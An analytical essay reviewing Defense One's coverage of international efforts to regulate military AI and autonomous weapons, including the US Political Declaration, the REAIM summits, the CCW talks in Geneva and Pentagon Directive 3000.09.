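# Defense One's Reporting on International Rules for Military AI and Autonomous Weapons

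## Defense One and the three sets of talks it reports on

Defense One is a US news website about defence and national security, written mainly for people who work in those fields. It has reported on three separate attempts by governments to agree international rules for artificial intelligence in war. In 2023 the United States drafted a Political Declaration on military AI and asked other governments to endorse it. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. In Geneva, the parties to a UN weapons convention have argued for more than a decade about weapons that pick their own targets.

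### The site, its staff and its stories

Atlantic Media, then the publisher of *The Atlantic*, launched Defense One in July 2013. Kevin Baron, the first executive editor, wrote in Defense One's *Letter from the Editor* (2013) that he hoped to reach national security leaders, "influential professionals, stakeholders and citizens". Government Executive (2013), a sister publication about the federal government, introduced his colleagues Stephanie Gaskell and Kedar Pavgi at the launch. The site now belongs to GovExec, a Washington publisher owned by the investment firm Growth Catalyst Partners. GovExec's *Ten Years of Defense One* reported well over a million page views a month and quoted an Army colonel who called the site the most read publication among Army leaders. GovExec was promoting its own site, but the colonel's description fits the audience Baron wanted to reach.

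Defense One lists only seven journalists, with Bradley Peniston as executive editor. Patrick Tucker, the science and technology editor, has the beat closest to military AI. He spent nine years as deputy editor of *The Futurist* and wrote *The Naked Future* (2014), a book about prediction and personal data. His archive on Nextgov, another GovExec site, includes headlines critical of the Pentagon, such as "Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy".

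Outside writers can submit commentary to a section called Ideas, and the opinions there are their own. The site's daily newsletter, The D Brief, rounds up defence news, including other outlets' stories, so an item in it may not be Defense One's own reporting. The articles below are news stories and staff analysis.

- **21 November 2017.** Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations* (2017): Russia rejects any ban or regulation during the first formal week of UN talks, and delegates blame the chair for the lack of progress.
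- **February 2023.** Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023): US officials preview the Political Declaration just before its launch in the Netherlands.
- **2 July 2026.** Williams (2026), in *Under new management*: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the creation of a new manager's post for the Pentagon's unmanned systems.
- **30 September 2026.** Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*: Hegseth announces plans for a twelfth combatant command.
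- **7 October 2026.** Tucker (2026), in *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*: the new command has a big task but does not start from scratch.

Only the 2017 and 2023 stories are about international rules; the later ones are about the forces such rules would govern. The list has no stories on the Seoul and A Coruña summits or on the Geneva talks after 2017, but it comes from a limited search, and Defense One may well have covered them.

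The site earns its money from advertising and events, some of which are closely related to military AI. In October 2026 its menu of topics listed a sponsored section called "Autonomous Airpower" alongside the newsroom's own "AI & Autonomy". Its 2025 conference on military AI, Defense One's *Genius Machines 2025*, had a paying underwriter and speakers from OpenAI, Scale AI, the data-storage company Pure Storage and the US military's European Command. Tucker and a GovExec manager who works on client accounts were among the moderators. The conference was promoted with a call for militaries to embrace AI, because "those who hesitate will be left behind". Small trade publications often work this way. In Digiday's *Atlantic Media takes a page from Quartz with Defense One*, the site's publisher said that sometimes "the quality" of the readers counts, not their number.

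None of this is evidence that an advertiser has shaped a story. The site's choice of sources shows its position more clearly. Everyone quoted in the 2023 article on the Political Declaration is a US official, two of them unnamed. The article has no comment from a treaty campaigner or from a government that Washington hoped to win over. The 2017 article draws on a wider range of sources, with unnamed people who attended the talks and two Washington analysts who disagree about how to read Russia's statement. Defense One gives readers good access to American officials' thinking, but they have to look elsewhere for much of the response to it.

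### Who takes part, and what binds

Only governments can endorse the Political Declaration. A state that does so agrees "verbally (but not legally)", as Defense One puts it, to a list of practices for building, testing and using military AI, so no court can enforce the list. The declaration covers data collection, testing and monitoring for all kinds of military AI, while the UN talks concern one class of weapon. A State Department official told Breaking Defense, another US defence news site, that the declaration was a way to make progress on other issues while the disagreement in Geneva went on, not an attempt to bypass the UN talks.

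The REAIM summits let in more people, including companies, academics and civil society groups as well as government delegations. Each summit ends with a document that governments may endorse, and the Council on Foreign Relations counted about sixty endorsing countries at each of the first two and thirty-five at the third. These documents are not legally binding either. Lee, in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, reported that 96 countries sent representatives to Seoul, including the United States and China, and that the text they discussed was more practical than its predecessor but still had no legal force. The summits do give governments that seldom discuss the subject a chance to talk. The Carnegie Council (2024) reported that Chinese representatives in Seoul privately voiced concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza.

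Only the Geneva talks could produce law. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which, according to Duck of Minerva's *The New Mineshaft Gap* (2015), aims to limit or prohibit weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention has five protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon; one bans blinding lasers. (The post also lists cluster bombs, but a separate 2008 treaty bans those.) A sixth protocol could cover lethal autonomous weapons systems, which diplomats call LAWS and campaigners call "killer robots". It would be a legally binding instrument, meaning it would create legal duties, but only for the states that joined it.

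Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all CCW parties, has done the detailed work. It writes reports and draft texts but cannot make a treaty. The parties must first agree to negotiate one and then agree on the text.

They take both decisions by consensus. In the CCW a proposal passes without a vote if no party formally objects. A government can let through a text it dislikes by keeping quiet, but a single objection stops the text, whatever the other 127 parties want. Support for negotiations had been growing quickly. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, had earlier counted 42 states, about a third of the membership, behind a joint statement of readiness to move towards negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that 70 of the 128 parties now favoured moving to negotiations. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia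 nevertheless blocked formal negotiations at the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, and that the parties agreed to go on talking until 2028.

A country can often change the wording of a text just by threatening to block it, because the others would rather have a weak text than none. Human Rights Watch complained that Russia and the United States had weakened the experts' final report in 2026 in this way, though the report kept a passage on human control and judgment.

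A state that could simply decline to join a protocol may still block it, probably because a protocol adopted in the convention's name would set a standard by which other governments would judge that state's weapons. Supporters can respond by negotiating outside the CCW, which Human Rights Watch (2021) presented before an earlier review conference as the alternative to approving negotiations inside it. Governments went outside it to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. The best argument for accepting consensus is therefore that it keeps the states with the most advanced weapons in the talks. The rule also does not always produce deadlock. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports that in April 2016, after a week of informal meetings, 94 states agreed by consensus on a recommendation that led to the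 expert group.

### Directive 3000.09

American officials bring the Pentagon's own policy to all of these meetings: Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in November 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, Kahn (2023) judged that the new version clarified the old one but changed little of substance.

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A missile fired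 at a formation that an operator has chosen is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last part of the flight. A drone sent to search a valley and destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous. The directive also covers non-lethal weapons, which the word "lethal" in the UN's term LAWS appears to exclude.

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice. The first review comes before "formal development", when a project leaves the laboratory and becomes a programme to build a weapon. Two under secretaries of defense, for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that the weapon is designed to stay within the time and area its commander intended, and to break off or ask for instructions if it can't. They also check that the design accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets,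 that there is a plan for realistic testing, and that lawyers have made a preliminary review. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that research before this stage needs no such approval.

The second review comes before the weapon is fielded. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research, and the officials look for results instead of plans: tests that allow for enemy countermeasures, adequate training for operators, proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it goes wrong, and a finished legal review. If the military later substantially changes the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment, the weapon has to go through both reviews again.

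Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the process. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that these systems target objects and not people. A ship's anti-missile gun is the usual example. Some non-lethal weapons used against equipment are also exempt.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver does not exempt a weapon from the law of war, or from the directive's separate requirement that the armed services check each weapon's legality. It is hard to tell how much the system has mattered in practice. Breaking Defense (2019) wrote that nobody had ever used the waiver. In 2023 Breaking Defense cited a Pentagon statement that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review, which could mean that none had qualified or that some had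 received waivers. It found more recent statements vaguer.

The directive's best-known phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment". Weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise such judgment whenever they use force. The glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operating state", but not this phrase. The reviewers look for human judgment in planning an attack as well as in using the weapon. Under that wording, a commander who decides where to send a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target could meet the standard without approving each shot.

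Contrary to a common belief, the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each use of lethal force. The 2019 article in Breaking Defense reported a "strong argument" that the United States had already sworn off killer robots, since officials had promised for years to keep a human in the loop. But if the senior officials approve a weapon, the directive's flow chart ends with an instruction to proceed. Task & Purpose's *In first update in a decade, the Pentagon plans for AI's increased role in warfare* reported that Horowitz had confirmed that the directive prohibits no type of weapon.

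Critics accept that the process is real but object that the directive offers nothing more. Human Rights Watch (2023) granted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies in place, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it applies only to the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, the police or the border agencies. The definition is also disputed within the United States. Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, for an update rather than an overhaul. Either change would be up to the Pentagon, since a directive, unlike a treaty, gives other governments no say in its wording and no right to complain if the Pentagon changes it.

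## The US case for voluntary rules: the Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

US officials previewed the Political Declaration for reporters on 15 February 2023, the day before its release. Defense One's story, "US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact", quotes a senior State Department official and a senior defense official, both unnamed. It also quotes an email from Bonnie Jenkins, then under secretary of state for arms control and international security, who was about to present the text in the Netherlands. Jenkins wrote that Washington wanted to promote responsible behaviour, build an international consensus and lower the risk of accidental conflict through more openness and communication.

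The two unnamed officials talked more about which countries would sign. The State Department official hoped for "not just a NATO buy-in" but support from Asia and Latin America, where many governments might think military AI concerned only the great powers. The defense official drew a contrast with "the more opaque policies of countries like Russia and China", and said that neither had publicly explained how it makes sure its military AI works safely and as intended.

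Defense One also says, in its own words and not an official's, that one reason for acting outside the UN is that the Geneva talks touch only "a very small and specific aspect" of how AI will change armed forces. That describes the talks fairly, but the story leaves out that the United States also opposed a treaty on the weapons the talks do cover. A reader could easily conclude that Washington was only filling a gap the UN had left.

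Reporting from the summit itself covered more of the argument. In *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, Sterling (2023) wrote for Reuters that powerful countries, including the United States, were reluctant to accept legal limits that might put them behind their rivals. Human Rights Watch told Reuters that Washington should stop tinkering with declarations and start negotiating binding law. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, called the US proposal a "missed opportunity". The same day, the Arms Control Association published its assessment, *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023). Defense One's article was a preview, written before critics had a final text to react to, but Washington's resistance to a treaty was already known.

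### Why voluntary rules might achieve more

The case for the American approach is stronger than the officials' few quoted remarks suggest. A voluntary text can move quickly because governments that dislike it can stay out but cannot block it. It is also easier to change. Governments that endorse the Political Declaration agree to refine its measures or add new ones, and parliaments do not have to ratify an amendment. Jenkins said in The Hague that militaries' uses of AI "will undoubtedly change in the coming years", as the magazine Coffee or Die reported.

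The declaration's breadth matters at least as much. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks stress in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) that "military AI capabilities" covers more than weapons. The term also includes payroll and promotion software, intelligence analysis and systems that advise commanders. A program that recommends targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon, so a treaty on such weapons might not cover it, yet its mistakes can also kill people. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) describes Israel's use of such programs to identify and track targets in Gaza.

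Governments that would refuse a treaty may still accept guidance, and their officials may then pick up better habits from other militaries. Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, argued in Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) that governments also need a place to discuss practical difficulties with one another without activists present. Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) found some support for soft rules in the history of drone warfare, where policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may have done more in practice than regulation. It also quoted Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who warned that many countries will not take part if the process goes "too fast, too soon".

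One objection is that only governments that already behave well will sign. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, supports the declaration but concedes that talking only to those who agree is "simply writing down an existing norm". That would be a serious problem if every endorser had a policy like the Pentagon's, but many do not. Michael Horowitz, who had been in charge of the Pentagon's policy, and Lauren Kahn wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in 2026 that states were deploying military AI under "a patchwork of haphazard policies", if they had any. A military with no testing rules could learn a lot from one that has them, so on this view the training and advice that follow the signatures matter more than the signatures themselves.

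### What an endorsing government agrees to do

The final text, from November 2023, has ten measures. The first is that governments should make sure their armed forces adopt the other nine. At a meeting in March 2024, the endorsing governments divided those nine among three working groups.

- Oversight, led by Austria: legal reviews or similar steps, supervision by senior officials of systems whose failure would have grave consequences, and efforts to reduce unintended bias.
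- Accountability, led by Canada and Portugal: appropriate care by the people who build and use the systems, documentation that the military can audit, and training for users and those who approve use. The training should also counter automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice without thinking.
- Assurance, led by the United States and Bahrain: well-defined uses for each system, rigorous testing throughout its life, and safeguards such as the ability to switch it off if it misbehaves.

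Much of this comes from existing American policy. Steene and Jenks cite the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 as an example of the oversight they mean, and trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. They explain that the measure covers only "unintended" bias because a military might deliberately build a preference into its software, for instance to promote more air-defence officers.

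The wording lets each government decide for itself what care, testing and safeguards are "appropriate". Governments must make documentation available to their own defence personnel, and Steene and Jenks say expressly that nobody outside the defence establishment need be able to audit it. Endorsers promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but there is no inspection or common reporting form, so outsiders have little means of telling whether a government has changed its practice or only signed.

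### The nuclear clause and other changes

Defense One's 2023 story said a key aspect of the declaration was that any state that signed would agree to involve humans in any potential use of nuclear weapons. This was accurate for the February text. Depp quotes the clause, which called for "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The November version does not include the clause.

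According to Depp, many of the governments Washington was courting did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. A government that believes nobody should have such weapons sees a sentence on the proper way to decide to use them as acceptance. The United States therefore dropped a clause about nuclear safety to win over countries with no nuclear arms. Depp thinks this changed little in American policy, because the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already contained the commitment, and Britain and France had joined the United States in a statement with the same wording. But the United States lost the chance to get other nuclear powers to accept it.

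Depp notes that no other country had publicly endorsed the February text. The declaration therefore never bound any government except the United States, even politically, to the commitment that Defense One picked out. The site could not have known this in February 2023, but people reading the story now need the correction.

Sterling reported that the February text called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in AI weapons, the standard in Directive 3000.09. The November text dropped that phrase too. It says personnel should exercise "appropriate care" and, in the measure on training, make "appropriate context-informed judgments". Depp's comparison does not mention this change, and the reason for it is unclear. It may have helped win endorsements, since governments no longer had to adopt the American side's phrase in the Geneva argument over human control. Austria, which took on the oversight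 group, had introduced a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The November text also states that endorsement is "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere, so a government could endorse it and keep campaigning for a treaty.

The other edits are smaller, and some make the text stronger. It now mentions automation bias, and it requires methods and data to be transparent to defence personnel as well as auditable. The November text still commits endorsers to "pursue continued discussions" among themselves, so Depp is mistaken in writing that the negotiators removed a promise to keep discussing the measures.

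### Nearly sixty governments, then a halt

With the nuclear clause gone, support grew quickly. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states, including the United States, had endorsed the declaration. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the total at 47 later that month. By January 2024 it was 51, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new 'responsible AI' declaration* (2024). In October, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said it was almost 60, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024).

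The officials in Defense One's story had hoped for signatures from beyond NATO, and Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic all joined in the first months. But Depp found in March 2024 that more than half the endorsers were European and that Norway, a NATO member, was missing. Russia and China did not join. DefenseScoop, using archived copies of web pages, listed Israel among the later endorsers, whereas the Carnegie Council had written in September 2024 that Israel had endorsed none of these initiatives. If DefenseScoop is right, the declaration's endorsers included a country whose wartime use of AI was among the most criticised in the world, which shows the declaration's breadth but raises doubts about its power to restrain anyone.

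The follow-up work began on 19 and 20 March 2024, when the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Breaking Defense reported that 46 of the governments had endorsed the declaration and 14 came as observers. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told the site that the declaration must not be "just a piece of paper". Pentagon staff demonstrated an online toolkit for checking AI projects against ethical principles. US officials said they also had things to learn, for instance from Ukraine's use of AI and autonomy in war. The working groups were to spend a year on the details before a second conference in 2025.

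They seem not to have got that far. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published in February 2026, reports that the process "stopped" with the change of administration in 2025. That same month, Horowitz and Kahn described the declaration's training and advice for other militaries as "previously done" and suggested that the REAIM summits take it over. Neither piece reports that the United States has formally withdrawn its endorsement. The declaration's text still exists, but the part that best answered the critics depended on one government's willingness to organise meetings. A treaty can also weaken when a major power loses interest, but its members keep their legal duties in the meantime.

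### The Hague and Seoul

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first REAIM summit, held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. Jenkins launched the American declaration there. Defense One's preview mentions the summit only as "an AI in warfare conference in the Netherlands".

At the summit in The Hague, governments endorsed a short Call to Action on responsible military AI. Sterling counted more than 60, while Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gave 57. It is the only one of the three summit texts that both the United States and China endorsed. China's representative, Jian Tan, said at the summit that countries should not seek "absolute military advantage" through AI and should work through the UN. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Israel attended but did not sign.

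At the Seoul summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, the United States and 60 other countries endorsed a Blueprint for Action. It contained 20 actions and applied to every military use of AI, from logistics to nuclear weapons. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) reported that 30 countries at the summit did not endorse it, including China, India and Israel.

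According to Just Security, China objected mainly to the blueprint's language on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Pacific Foundation offers two other motives: China may have wanted to remain free to catch up with the United States, and it prefers rules made at the UN to rules it sees as Western. These explanations are compatible, and the third summit provides a rough test of them.

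### A Coruña without the United States

The third summit, in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, produced a text called Pathways to Action. China did not endorse it even though it has no nuclear clause, so the earlier nuclear language cannot have been China's only difficulty.

Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported for Reuters that 35 of the 85 countries attending had signed. (The story implies that China had also stayed out in 2023, which Reuters' report from The Hague contradicts.) The total later rose to 39 in *Artificial Urgency* and to 40 by 26 February in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, an international affairs school in Singapore. An undated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names 45 countries. Support therefore fell after Seoul, but by less than the first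 headlines suggested. The 45 include Norway and the Philippines, the two countries that Depp most wanted to see join the American declaration.

REAIM (2026) invited governments to train operators, review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails and test systems for defined uses. These measures resemble what Washington had been asking of others since 2023. The text added a national official responsible for military AI, incident reporting, possible visits to other countries' facilities, and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Most of these additions are qualified by "consider", "encourage" or "where feasible". Even so, Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies.

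Washington has not said why it declined, and *Artificial Urgency* reports that no state issued an official statement on its decision either way. The article links the absences to the more detailed text. That may be part of the reason, but the text overlaps with the American declaration, so it is hard to believe that the detail alone put the United States off.

The administration's conduct elsewhere is a better guide, and it shows little interest in international norms for military AI, including voluntary ones. In late 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, saying it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and warning of "centralized control" over a critical technology and over American forces. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, had sponsored the resolution, and the United States had supported an earlier version.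 Russia also opposed it (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). According to Just Security, the AI strategy that the Pentagon published in January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and requires only that uses of AI be lawful. None of this is about the A Coruña text, which creates no UN body and controls nobody.

Observers offer other explanations. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises a Beijing Daily reporter, Jin Liang, who thinks the United States wants to protect its technological lead and write the rules with its allies alone. The claim about allies fits the Biden administration's policy better than its successor's, since allies made up much of the group that signed in Spain. Jin attributes China's absence to vague principles and a fear of being held back while it catches up. China's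 official account of the summit gives no reason, but reports that the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, called for weapons to remain under human control and for the UN to play its part.

The American absence probably kept other countries from signing too. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between Washington and Europe had made some countries wary of joint agreements, and Horowitz and Kahn argued that governments hesitate to sign principles that a great power might oppose. Horowitz and Kahn still want middle powers to carry on, since middle powers started the summits. RSIS agrees that this is possible, but thinks a fourth summit should work on putting safeguards into practice, not on producing another document. When RSIS published that advice, three weeks after the A Coruña summit, no country had offered to host the next one.

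## The dispute over a binding treaty at the UN

The Geneva talks began before the American declaration and the REAIM summits. The CCW parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The formal Group of Governmental Experts first met in November 2017. Patrick Tucker wrote Defense One's story about that week, "Russia to the United Nations: Don't Try to Stop Us From Building Killer Robots", according to Discover's *Forget Bans*.

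### Defense One's story of November 2017

Tucker first described the hopes of arms control advocates. The expert group had more diplomatic weight than the earlier meetings and a mandate to work towards a definition of lethal autonomy. Defense One reported that those hopes were gone by the end of the week, partly because of Russia and partly because of how the chair had run the meeting.

Russia had argued in a written statement dated 10 November that no working examples of such weapons existed and that people's understanding of so wide a class of weapons was "rather approximate", so there was no case for banning or restricting them in advance. It added that civilian and military systems use the same technologies and are hard to tell apart, so restrictions might deprive people of the benefits of civilian autonomy. Tucker called this a "lawyerly attempt" to prevent progress. His boldest claim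 was that Russia would not adhere to any ban, moratorium or regulation. In the passages he quoted, Russia argues against new rules but does not say it would refuse to follow them.

Several attendees blamed Amandeep Singh Gil, the Indian ambassador who chaired the group. They told Defense One that he let a chaotic general discussion of AI take up the week, shut down delegates who tried to return to definitions, and echoed parts of the Russian position in his own paper. One participant said delegates were discouraged when the meeting ignored their governments' position papers, which have to clear many offices before they can be submitted. When asked, one attendee agreed that the lack of progress suited Russia.

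These people all spoke anonymously, and Gil's office had not commented by the time Defense One published the story. Their account of the week may well be right, but Gil probably mattered less than they thought. Long after Gil had stepped down as chair, a former member of the US delegation wrote in Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* that the group still had no agreed definition after ten years.

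The story also quotes Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who found it incongruous for Russia to say that the weapons did not exist while Russian companies seemed to be racing to build them. Kalashnikov was already marketing weapons with autonomous targeting and firing. Sam Bendett, a Russia specialist at the Center for Naval Analyses, told the publication that he thought the position was more nuanced than its strongest language, because Russians were unsure how AI would work in battle. He was not surprised that Moscow had resisted, since it regularly defends the freedom of sovereign states to choose their own military course. But his research also documented a Russian military robotics plan running to 2025, and he counted at least ten defence ministry research centres looking at autonomy in war. Scharre and Bendett could both be right, since a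 government that does not know how a technology will be useful has a reason to keep its options open.

The story does not give the American position on a ban. Its only mention of US policy is Scharre's remark that Washington has a "detailed policy in place" on autonomous weapons, which he contrasted with Russia's vagueness. The remark was true, but a reader could easily conclude from it that the two governments were on opposite sides over a treaty. Discover gave a clearer picture by including Scharre's point that none of the 22 or so countries calling for a ban was a major military power developing the technology. Defense One's 2023 story on the Political Declaration did not give the US position on a ban either.

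### The American position since 2018

In August 2018, nine months after Tucker's story, American and Russian diplomats both resisted a treaty at the expert group's meeting. Joshua Dorosin, a State Department lawyer, called negotiations "premature", whether on a treaty, a political declaration or a code of conduct. *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (Klare, 2018) reported that about two dozen countries wanted a legal ban, while France and Germany led a group that preferred a political declaration on human control. The United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea rejected both. That November the CCW parties agreed only to continue the talks. The Future of Life Institute (2018), which campaigns against such weapons, complained that the parties had left even less time for decisions.

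China was among the two dozen, but its support may not have required it to give up much. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’*, China has proposed a definition that covers only indiscriminate lethal systems that no human oversees and nobody can switch off. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so banning it would not affect most of the systems in dispute.

Klare attributed the American resistance partly to the first Trump administration's hostility to international agreements and partly to a wish to stay ahead of China and Russia in AI. The second explanation fits later events better, because the resistance continued under President Biden. Dorosin returned to Geneva in December 2021 and proposed a non-binding code of conduct, which he had called premature three years earlier. The Daily Star's *US proposes ‘code of conduct’ at UN for killer robots* reported that he still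 rejected a "legally-binding instrument", and that India criticised the idea too. Klare's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (2022) reported that the CCW's sixth review conference ended on 17 December without binding controls.

In March 2023 the State Department told Breaking Defense that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a treaty. It said negotiations were "likely to fail" because governments still disagreed about which weapons they meant and what the problem was. The department wanted the group first to clarify how existing law restricts the weapons, starting from a 2022 proposal by the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. After that, it said, the group could "responsibly develop" a treaty, so even governments that wanted one should support the proposal as an intermediate step.

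The statements of 2026 sound less conditional. In March the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. On 4 September Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. A senior diplomat told her that Washington favoured something like guidelines because it considered that humanitarian law already governs the conduct of war. Two diplomats said the United States had formally approached at least six governments to win support for its view of the draft. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that Washington was trying to reach consensus.

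Over eight years, American officials went from rejecting any new text to proposing a voluntary one, but they never accepted negotiations on a binding text.

### The case for a treaty

With most weapons, a person picks the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that someone who launches an autonomous weapon probably will not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. The law expects that person to distinguish civilians from fighters, and to call off an attack if the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. That harm is hard to weigh when the place and time of the strike are unknown, because a market square that is empty when a drone takes off may be full when it finds a target.

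Supporters also doubt that software can make the distinctions the law requires. Klare gives the examples of distinguishing an armed fighter from a civilian and recognising that a wounded soldier can no longer fight. These doubts are much stronger for weapons that target people than for those that target radars or ships at sea.

Supporters of a treaty argue that an autonomous weapon's mistake could clearly wrong its victims and leave nobody to prosecute. War crimes law mostly punishes people who intended the harm or knew that it would follow. A commander who could not foresee that a weapon would attack a bus may have neither intended nor known about the harm, and the engineers who wrote its software are even further from the decision. Supporters therefore want duties that apply before launch, so that a commander who sends out a weapon without enough control over it has already broken a rule.

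Human Rights Watch (2018) added the moral argument that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it would make fewer errors than a soldier. It cited the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law under which weapons must not violate "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". The organisation asked the CCW parties to write this principle into law for autonomous weapons, which suggests that the clause does not settle the matter by itself.

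Treaty supporters say existing law governs what commanders may attack but does not specify how much control a person must keep over a weapon that selects its own targets. Few claim that the law does not address such weapons at all, and Human Rights Watch argued in 2021 that a treaty would clarify and strengthen it. Human Rights Watch (2019) called a treaty the "only viable option" and wanted it to ban fully autonomous weapons and require meaningful human control over the critical functions of other weapons.

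### The American and Russian cases against one

The United States replies that existing law already covers the commander in these examples. It argues that the duties to distinguish civilians, weigh the harm and take precautions apply to every weapon, so an officer who launches one without good reason to think its use will stay within those limits already breaks the law. Responsibility stays with the people who design, approve and use the system. On this view, a treaty that shifted the discussion to technical "control" over machines could distract from the duties of the people in charge.

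American officials also object to any fixed threshold of control. The Lieber Institute's article compares a system that defends against drones in a high-threat area with a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to attack) in a crowded city. The defensive system may need much less human input, so one standard could be too strict for it or too lax for the munition. The former delegate writing in Just Security adds that "meaningful human control" means different things to different governments, which makes it a poor basis for a legal duty.

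Part of the American case against a ban is humanitarian. *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reported that Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who was vice chairman of a government commission on AI, expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people do in battle. If he is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. The commission's final report urged Washington to reject a ban because Russian or Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", according to The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021). A government that would cheat on a treaty would presumably ignore a code of conduct too, so this objection supports voluntary rules less clearly than it seems to. It supports them mainly because a country can drop a code quickly when a rival cheats.

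The dispute over control is also smaller than the speeches suggest. The Lieber Institute's article warns that a rigid rule could keep operators in "constant manual mode". But the draft that the expert group was discussing in 2026 said that human judgment and control "does not imply constant direct human control", and it allowed the level of control to vary with the setting and the weapon. That answers much of the American complaint about fixed thresholds.

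The remaining difference is between judgment and control. An officer can exercise judgment by thinking carefully before launching a weapon, but then have no way to affect what it does. Control also requires that the user be able to limit the weapon, and perhaps stop it. Just Security reports that many governments therefore find the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" too weak.

The Lieber Institute paper, which is fairly sympathetic to the American view, gives an awkward example from Gaza. Operators there often spent about twenty seconds on each person picked out by Lavender, an Israeli target-recommendation program. A human approved every strike, but the approval often meant little. The example should worry anyone who relies on human judgment as a safeguard. However, it does not clearly support a treaty, which might not cover programs that only recommend targets.

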